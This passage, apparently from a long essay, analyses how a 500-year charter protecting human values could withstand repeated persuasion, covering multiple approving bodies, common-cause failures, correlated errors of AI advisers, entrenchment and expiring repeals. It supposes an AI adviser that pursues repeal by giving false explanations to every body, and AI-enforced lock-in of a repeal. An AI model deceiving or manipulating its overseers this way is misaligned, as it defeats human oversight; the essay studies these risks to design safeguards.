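More approvals also make it harder to repeal a charter that really is a mistake. If each of six bodies would recognise a sound case 90% of the time, all six would do so only 53% of the time. The drafters can do better by requiring seven approvals out of eight. A sound case then passes 81% of the time, and the chance that any of 10,000 unsound attempts succeeds is 0.7%, slightly lower than with six out of six. This works only if the bodies are much more likely to accept sound arguments than unsound ones. If a persuader can make both kinds equally convincing,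 both will pass equally often, however many approvals are required.

The approvals also have to lapse. If a body's consent remained valid while the persuader worked on the others, the persuader would need to win each body over only once. With six bodies and a 10% chance of success per attempt, it would have a 97% chance of collecting all the approvals within 50 attempts at each body. Something similar happened in the United States, where Congress sent the states an amendment on its members' pay in 1789, and enough of them had ratified it by 1992 for it to become the Twenty-Seventh Amendment. The charter should require all the bodies to approve the same text within a short period, and to start again if they don't.

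The bodies should also vote at the same time, without knowing each other's votes. Suppose the first body agrees to repeal 10% of the time, but each of the others agrees half the time once it hears that the previous ones have agreed. The chance of repeal per attempt is then 0.3% instead of one in a million, and the chance within 100 attempts is 27%. This is a realistic danger, because people in one of the persuasion experiments became more accepting as soon as a fellow listener said it was convinced.

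### A single cause that defeats every body

In March 2011 a tsunami disabled twelve of the thirteen emergency diesel generators at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan. The owners had installed several so that another could take over if one broke down, but the flood reached most of them, or the equipment they relied on, at the same time. The surviving generator was air-cooled, so it did not need the seawater pumps that the wave had wrecked.

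Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that one influence defeats several supposedly independent safeguards at once. Suppose one attempt in a thousand uses an argument that convinces every approving body. Repeal is then 63% likely within 1,000 attempts, although the separate weaknesses of six bodies would have contributed only about 0.1%. Adding more bodies does not reduce the risk from such an argument. To keep the total risk at 1% over 10,000 attempts, the chance of a common-cause failure has to be below one in a million per attempt, as strict a limit as the drafters would have set for a single assembly.

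Even a small weakness shared by all the bodies can let the persuader win them over together. Safety engineers use a "beta factor", the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with the others. If the persuader wins over each body 10% of the time, a beta factor of only 1% is enough for it to win over all of them together once in 1,000 attempts.

A crisis, like an argument, can make several bodies give way together. Suppose that six bodies each have a 10% chance of giving way in an ordinary year and a 50% chance in a crisis, and that one year in fifty is a crisis. Their average chance is 10.8%, and applying the formula to that average gives a total risk of 0.08% over 500 annual attempts. But the chance that all six give way in a crisis year is about 1.6%, which comes to about 15% over the ten crises expected in 500 years. The risk would be the same if the bodies met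 in different cities and never spoke to one another. A rule that delayed every repeal vote until a crisis had passed would help if someone could reliably tell when it was over.

### When one AI advises every body

The most obvious common cause is a shared adviser. If the members of all six bodies ask the same AI system to explain a proposal, a false explanation will reach all of them. If that system has repeal as a goal, it only needs the members' trust to achieve it, and the six approvals may be little better than one.

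Giving each body a different AI system helps less than one might expect. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment testing whether programmers who work separately make independent mistakes. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of the same program. In a million tests, several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Some parts of the problem were hard, and people who had never met made the same mistakes on them.

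AI systems seem to have a similar problem. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when different companies had built them. Developers learn from one another and train on much of the same text, so buying six advisers from six companies would not give the assembly six independent opinions. However, the study used multiple-choice questions, which are very different from moral argument, where models' errors might be more or less correlated.

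Adding a body that makes different mistakes would help the drafters more than adding one that makes fewer. Suppose six bodies with AI advisers all give way to the same argument once in 1,000 attempts. A seventh with a similar adviser would probably give way too. A jury without AI advisers might be worse at most technical questions, but if it fell for that argument only one time in ten, it would cut the risk over 1,000 attempts from 63% to under 10%. Its members would still hear the persuader's arguments in conversation and in the news unless they lived apart for months, and people who agree to that may not be representative of the population.

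Another approach is to ask each body a different question. One might decide whether people could undo the proposed change, another whether the evidence for it was sound, and a third whether the people affected wanted it. An argument about personal identity that misled the third body would be unlikely to mislead engineers testing whether anyone could reverse an edit to a child's brain. But each body would then see only part of the case, and if one question were irrelevant, that body's approval would add nothing.

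Approvals can also come from bodies that sit at different times. Sweden's parliament normally has to pass a constitutional amendment twice, with an election in between, so that voters can replace the members before the second vote. This protects against a passing panic or a brief burst of persuasion. However, an adviser that served both parliaments would influence both votes, making them less independent.

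The assembly could check for shared weaknesses by sending all the bodies proposals with planted flaws. If two bodies each miss 10% of the flaws independently, they should both miss about 10 in 1,000. If they both miss 60, they share a weakness, and the drafters should replace one of them or its adviser. If all six miss the same flaw even once in 1,000 tests, independence is hardly believable, since at that miss rate independent bodies would all fail together only about once in a million tests. Independence is much harder to show. It would take about three million tests without a joint failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of one was below one in a million, and the persuader's best argument would probably not resemble any of those in the tests.

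### Wasting the budget

Sham proposals can block repeal permanently under an attempt budget, compared with up to seven years under a waiting period. If the charter allows ten repeal attempts, its defenders could submit ten feeble proposals in the first year and vote them all down, after which nobody could repeal it for the next 499 years. Password lockouts have the same flaw, since anyone who knows a username can lock out its owner by entering 100 wrong passwords. NIST lets agencies take extra steps to prevent this and provides a way to restore a disabled login. A charter could also have a recovery procedure, but the persuader would then try to exploit it.

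Requiring many sponsors for each attempt doesn't stop defenders from using up the budget if there are enough of them to sponsor attempts themselves. In New Caledonia, opponents of independence who held a third of the seats could have called the second and third votes themselves, and in 2019 members of the main loyalist alliance joined the independence parties in requesting the second. When one side expects to win the next vote but fears losing the one after, it has good reason to use up the budget early.

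Sham proposals do less damage under a rising threshold. In the 100-member assembly, ten of them would raise the requirement for the eleventh proposal from 62 votes to 68, making an honest repeal harder but still possible. They do even less damage when repeal needs multiple approvals, because they don't change the requirement, though they might tire the approving bodies or lead them to dismiss every proposal unread.

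The drafters could also divide the budget among groups in the assembly. If ten groups each received a tenth of the permitted risk, each could waste only its own share. A persuader could still win over several groups and combine their shares, but the total would stay within the 1%. Someone would have to decide what counts as a group, and a movement formed 200 years later might find that the old groups held all the shares.

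If only proposals that came close to passing counted against the attempt budget, sham proposals would not use it up, just as hopeless questions don't use up the budget of the reusable holdout. The persuader could then use sham proposals as rehearsals. To prevent this, the assembly would have to keep the vote totals secret and announce only that a proposal had failed. But the public could hardly check such votes, and the persuader could still ask members how they had voted.

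### Changing the rule that counts

The persuader can first try to change the rule that sets the budget or names the bodies that must agree, as it can with a resubmission limit. If repeal needs six approvals but a single committee appoints the six bodies, the persuader only has to win over the committee. With a 10% chance each time, the persuader will more likely than not succeed within seven attempts, and it can then fill the bodies with its allies.

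The US Constitution has the same weakness. It forbids depriving a state of its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, but the clause doesn't expressly protect itself. Legal scholars have long debated whether one ordinary amendment could delete the clause and a second could then reduce a state's vote. The charter's drafters can close this gap by stating that any change to the list of bodies, their appointment or the budget needs the same approvals as repeal.

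Protecting every clause this strongly would prevent the assembly from fixing a mistake about vaccines. *Tiered Constitutional Design* (Dixon and Landau, 2018) describes a common compromise in which most of a constitution is fairly easy to amend, but changes to its core require more, such as a larger majority, a referendum or the consent of other institutions. A charter built this way could let the assembly correct a definition by ordinary vote and require the six approvals only for changes to what people may do to human values.

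Someone then has to decide which procedure a proposal needs. In California, campaigners can put an "amendment" to the state constitution on the ballot by petition, while two-thirds of the legislature must first approve a more fundamental "revision". A persuader would try hard to have its proposal classed as an amendment. Dixon and Landau find that enforcement of such distinctions is often imperfect and that would-be autocrats can easily get around some of them, though they think the design can still slow or deter dangerous changes. The safest rule for the charter would require all six bodies to agree that a proposal is minor before the assembly may treat it as minor, but that would make small corrections almost as slow as repeal.

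French leaders recently tried to replace the Nouméa Accord, which contained New Caledonia's limit. The signatories of a January 2026 deal said it set out new ways of exercising the right to self-determination, according to Tahiti Infos' *Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2026). The French constitution protects the accord, so the change needed the consent of both houses of parliament, then of a joint sitting, and finally of New Caledonia's voters. Devpolicy Blog's *After Bougival* (2026) reports that the Senate passed the bill in February, but the National Assembly rejected it in April, by 190 votes to 107, without debating it. The government had no majority there. The bill's opponents ranged from the left to the far right and had little else in common, so one argument would probably not have won them all over.

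## Repeals that can be reversed

Caps, thresholds and multiple approvals are all meant to prevent repeal, but a charter can also survive a repeal if people can reinstate it. The persuader then has to keep winning arguments for the charter to stay repealed.

### A charter that can come back

Suppose the assembly has a 1% chance of repealing the charter in any year it is in force, and a 10% chance of restoring it in any year it is not. The charter then stands for an average of 100 years before each repeal, and each repeal lasts an average of 10 years. In the long run, the charter is in force for 100 of every 110 years, or 91% of the time. Over 500 years, there would be four or five repeals and about 45 years without the charter, on average.

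That 91% doesn't shrink as attempts accumulate, so long as the yearly chances of repeal and restoration stay the same. If the persuader tried every month, with a 1% chance each time, the yearly chance of repeal would rise to 11.4% and the charter would be in force only 47% of the time. If the persuader instead cut the yearly chance of restoration from 10% to 1%, the charter would be in force half the time.

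If 5% of repeals are final, meaning that nobody can undo them, the first final repeal is on average the 20th. By then the charter has been in force for 20 periods averaging 100 years each and out of force for 19 periods averaging 10 years each, so permanent loss comes after about 2,190 years on average. The earlier asymmetry returns, because a persuader needs only one final repeal and is still certain to get it eventually.

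| Share of repeals that are final | Average wait for permanent loss | Chance of permanent loss within 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never happens | 0% |
| 1% | 10,990 years | 4.5% |
| 5% | 2,190 years | 20% |
| 50% | 210 years | 91% |
| All | 100 years | 99.3% |

For a charter with a 500-year term, cutting the share of repeals that are final from 100% to 5% helps about as much as making the assembly 20 times harder to persuade.

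If there is even a 0.5% chance in each year without the charter that somebody does something irreversible, about 5% of repeals will become final before the assembly can restore the charter. A repeal can also become final without any irreversible act, because people may lose interest in restoring the charter. If the chance of restoration is 10% in the first year and halves every year after that, the chance that the charter never returns is 81%.

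### How a persuader makes its win last

Political parties have long shared the persuader's problem of making a victory last. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, divide their methods into formal and functional entrenchment. Formal entrenchment changes the rules for making decisions, for example by requiring a larger majority to reverse a law. Functional entrenchment changes who has the power or the motive to use the existing rules.

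One functional method is to strengthen allies or weaken opponents. In 2011 Wisconsin's Republican legislature sharply limited collective bargaining by public-sector unions, which generally support Democrats, but exempted the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor. America's Social Security pensions have no special legal protection against repeal, but the programme created so many defenders that politicians rarely dare to cut it, as President Franklin Roosevelt had intended. After a repeal of the charter, a persuader could likewise encourage an industry of clinics that edit grief out of embryos. The clinics' owners, staff and customers would all oppose restoring the charter.

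A winner can also change who belongs to the political community. Levinson and Sachs's examples include gerrymandering, limits on the right to vote and immigration law. In the persuader's case, the repeal alone might do this, since children who grew up without the capacity for grief would eventually sit in the assembly and might see no reason to protect it in others. Or the winner can move the decision to a friendlier body, such as a court, an agency or, in the charter's case, a panel of AI advisers.

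AI may make formal entrenchment much stronger too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that advanced AI could let people make binding commitments that last indefinitely, and that the constitution of a world government with no rivals could last for an extremely long time. A persuader that had won repeal of the charter could propose a new commitment never to restore it, enforced by AI systems, so that no further persuasion would be needed.

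The drafters could forbid any repeal that makes restoration harder. Courts already refuse to enforce laws that forbid their own repeal, but Levinson and Sachs find that courts mostly ignore functional entrenchment, in which a policy becomes hard to reverse without a formal rule protecting it. They also doubt that anyone can draw a clear line between functional entrenchment and ordinary politics. Any policy that benefits people gives them a reason to defend it. The drafters' clause would cover a new rule requiring a unanimous vote for restoration, but not the clinics.

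### Making repeals expire

The drafters could instead make every repeal temporary, so that the charter returns after, for example, ten years unless the assembly votes to renew the repeal. The persuader then has to win every renewal vote. If it has a 50% chance of winning each one, the repeal has about a 0.1% chance of surviving ten renewals. If its chance of winning each vote is 90%, the repeal's chance of surviving all ten is 35%, and at 99% it is 90%. Renewals will probably be easier to win than the original repeal, because by then people will have clinics to protect and will have seen that the repeal did not lead to disaster.

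Expiry dates have had this effect on American surveillance law. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress let investigators demand business records and "any tangible thing" from companies, and keep monitoring a suspect who changed phones. In 2004 it let them monitor foreigners suspected of terrorism without showing a link to any foreign group. All three powers were originally due to expire at the end of 2005 (Liu, 2021, *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*). Their supporters won at least eight extensions, some for only a few months. Even with a 90% chance of winning each extension, they would have had only a 43% chance of winning all eight.

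The extensions became harder to win after Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the government was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. In June 2015 the powers lapsed for a day, and Congress revived them only with new limits. They expired again on 15 March 2020. The House of Representatives had passed a three-year extension the week before, but as the digital-rights group EFF explains, the two chambers never agreed on the same bill. Opponents did not have to win a vote to abolish the powers, and a year later Congress had still not brought them back.

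The lapse was incomplete, however, because grandfather clauses let investigators keep using the powers in investigations begun before the deadline and for offences committed before it. A similar clause in a temporary repeal would let clinics finish any programme they had started, so a persuader would try to start as many as possible before the repeal expired.

A larger surveillance power, Section 702, lapsed in June 2026. It lets American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant, including those they exchange with Americans. According to AP's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026), the House rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198. Democrats withheld support largely because of President Trump's choice of acting intelligence chief, so a renewal can fail over a dispute that has little to do with the merits of the power.

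Collection continued after the law lapsed. KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) explains that a court authorises collection for a year at a time, and that the authorisation remains valid after the law expires. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that the authorisation ends on 17 March 2027. He also reports that leading Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew the law before the newly elected, more sceptical Congress took its seats, which shows that advocates who must win repeatedly can still choose when to ask.

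Applying the same device to the charter itself would undermine it. If the assembly had to renew the charter every ten years, the charter would face 49 renewals over 500 years. With a 99% chance of winning each one, it would have only a 61% chance of lasting its term. At 90%, it would have about one chance in 175. The persuader wouldn't need to convince a majority that the charter was wrong, since a deadlock or an unrelated quarrel would be enough to end it. One of the drafters' most important choices is therefore what happens when nobody decides anything. To protect the commitment, the charter should continue by default, while any repeal should expire unless renewed.

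### Delays and bans on irreversible acts

A repeal could also take effect only after a delay. Most of an AI's effect on opinions fades within ten months, so a one-year delay would give members time to recover from a persuasive speech. Requiring the assembly to confirm the repeal at the end of the year protects the charter better than only letting it cancel the repeal, because a tie or a boycott then leaves the charter in force instead of letting the repeal through. Like the second vote that Sweden requires on constitutional amendments, a confirming vote adds less protection if the same adviser talks to the members all year.

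Limits on resubmission should not apply to proposals to restore the charter. Otherwise, after one failed attempt at restoration, a rule meant to slow the persuader down would protect the repeal.

The most direct way to keep a repeal from becoming final is to ban irreversible acts for some time afterwards. If the charter has a 10% chance of being restored each year, the chance that it returns during the ban is 65% for a 10-year ban, 96% for a 30-year ban and 99.5% for a 50-year ban. Even if every repeal that outlasted a 50-year ban became final, the chance of permanent loss over 500 years would be a little over 2%.

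Economists have a reason to favour such a ban even when the irreversible act looks worthwhile. *Metis AI* (2026) describes a 1974 result by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher. When an irreversible decision has uncertain consequences, being able to decide differently after learning more has a value of its own, which they called quasi-option value. A calculation that compares only acting now with never acting omits this value.

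Suppose editing out grief has a 60% chance of turning out well, for a gain of 10 units, and a 40% chance of turning out badly, for a loss of 10. Acting now is worth 2 units on average. If the assembly could find out which by waiting 30 years, and the delay lost 1 unit, it would go ahead only in the good case, and waiting would be worth 5 on average. To get the assembly to act at once, a persuader would have to convince it that the delay would lose more than 4 units, or that the assembly would learn nothing in 30 years, which might well be true of a moral question.

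This charter forbids irreversible changes to human values, so a ban on irreversible acts is almost the same as a delayed repeal. The ban would achieve more for a stricter commitment that also forbade reversible changes, because people could try the reversible changes and see whether they liked them. In either case, the ban, like the limits on attempts, should be at least as hard to lift as the charter is to repeal.

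### What a strong barrier costs

Repeated attempts at repeal can endanger a good charter, but they are also the best hope of people living under a mistaken one, because a sound argument for repeal also needs to succeed only once. If that argument has a 1% chance of succeeding each year, it has a 99.3% chance of correcting the mistake within 500 years. If the drafters make the assembly a hundred times harder to persuade, the chance falls to 4.9%.

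Temporary repeals reduce this drawback because the assembly can grant them on weaker evidence, but they don't remove it. Some good reforms work only if people expect them to last. If a later assembly might outlaw an alteration, few parents would choose it for their child and few scientists would spend their careers developing it. If the sound argument is for something irreversible, a temporary repeal that bans irreversible acts gives its supporters nothing for decades.

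How much protection is justified depends on how likely people are to reason themselves into disaster. Wei Dai guessed that bad deliberation could easily destroy more than half of the future's potential value. His guess covers people who fail to think their way out of bad ideas, as well as people who adopt a bad idea under someone's influence and ask their AI systems to lock it in. Paul Christiano put the total at about a fifth, with 10% for "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10% for "hard" ones. Both figures are informal guesses.

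Dai and Christiano disagree mainly about whether people recover from bad ideas. Dai suspects that good habits of reasoning spread partly through conquest and economic rivalry, and that without such pressure they would drift as clothing fashions do. He cited acquaintances, one of whom he had trusted with much of his money, who became certain that the 2020 American election was stolen and whom he could not persuade otherwise. Christiano answered that he saw little evidence of *permanent* backsliding, and that the cases he knew of usually involved violence or insecure property. Dai conceded that he had no direct evidence either, since nobody can observe the far future. His examples show that clever people can hold a bad idea for months or years. A charter with a 10% yearly chance of restoration can survive such a period, provided that nobody makes the idea permanent in the meantime.

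Christiano thought the "easy" failures happened mainly because people could lock in a poor view. He was therefore most inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment that AI would make possible, though he accepted that this was paternalistic. Such a restriction would rule out a repeal that AI systems enforced forever, and presumably a charter that they enforced forever. It might allow a charter that expires after 500 years and can be repealed. Dai's best reply is that people can keep their options open without learning to choose well. If they are as bad at philosophy as he thinks, they may keep every option for 500 years and then pick a terrible one.

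Christiano has estimated that delaying the settlement of space loses about a billionth of its value per year. A delay of 500 years would therefore lose one part in two million, which is tiny compared with a risk of losing a fifth of the future. But this estimate concerns what distant generations stand to gain. People who live and die during the 500 years would lose all the benefit of the change, including those it would have spared great suffering.

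### Letting reflective AIs decide

A more radical objection to the charter is that it leaves the decision with the wrong people. Blogger Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that humanity should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems whose values change as they reflect on moral arguments. Like MacAskill, Adelstein thinks people today are probably making grave moral mistakes. One may be ignoring the suffering of wild animals, and people may soon make a far larger one by mistreating digital minds, meaning conscious beings that run on computers.

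The essay's estimates are much more pessimistic than Dai's. A future guided by a compromise among reasonable moral theories would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible one, and an unguided future would have less than a tenth of that. On these estimates, leaving people in charge would probably lose over 99% of the future's potential value.

Bentham's Bulldog argues that asking AI systems for advice would not be enough if people keep the final say. People will ignore the most important advice because it will be what they least want to hear, much as many who conclude that eating meat is wrong go on eating it. Bentham's Bulldog compares a human veto to letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. An assembly that has trained itself to resist persuasive AI would be especially likely to use that veto when it shouldn't.

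There is no agreed way to score moral philosophy, whereas chess players can tell that Carlsen is better than they are because he beats them. Before any handoff, the essay would require strong evidence that the AI systems had no hidden aims, had stable preferences and had made good decisions in lower-stakes work such as running a company. It suggests measuring their philosophical skill by surveying professional philosophers and designing benchmarks. In a podcast with Adelstein published by Forethought, the researcher Fin Moorhouse doubted that AI systems could evaluate their own philosophy as well as the plan needs. The two also discussed training AI systems with different rules of reasoning and seeing whether the systems converge. Such convergence would be more convincing if language models didn't share the same mistakes so often.

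A handoff also moves the problem of repeated persuasion without solving it. An AI system that changes its values in response to good arguments might also change them in response to a bad one, and other AI systems could keep trying to persuade it. Defenders can reply that it may come closer than any human to the ideal reasoner, whose chance of being misled has an upper limit. It would not get tired or trade its vote for a hospital. But that limit applies to evidence about a fixed question, and the question can change when a system revises its values.

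Drafters could also answer that the charter only postpones the decision. Bentham's Bulldog expects that by the time the charter expires in 500 years, people will either know whether they have solved alignment or be dead. The essay gives two reasons to be wary of postponement: measures that prevent a handoff in the short term make it less likely ever to happen, and fast technological change may force decisions that people are too slow to make. Its strongest reply is that the charter protects human values from irreversible change, and if those values permit the mistreatment of billions of digital minds, no later vote can undo 500 years of suffering.

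According to the essay, an early handoff should be reversible through a legal process, such as a constitutional convention, that would let people take back control. An assembly might like this because it could try the AI systems' judgement without giving up its own. But the route to a handoff favoured in the essay is to give digital minds political rights, after which they would eventually outnumber people so heavily that they made nearly all decisions. If they could vote on whether people should take back control, people would have a legal way to reverse the handoff but could not use it in practice. If only people could vote on it, a small minority would hold permanent power over everyone else.
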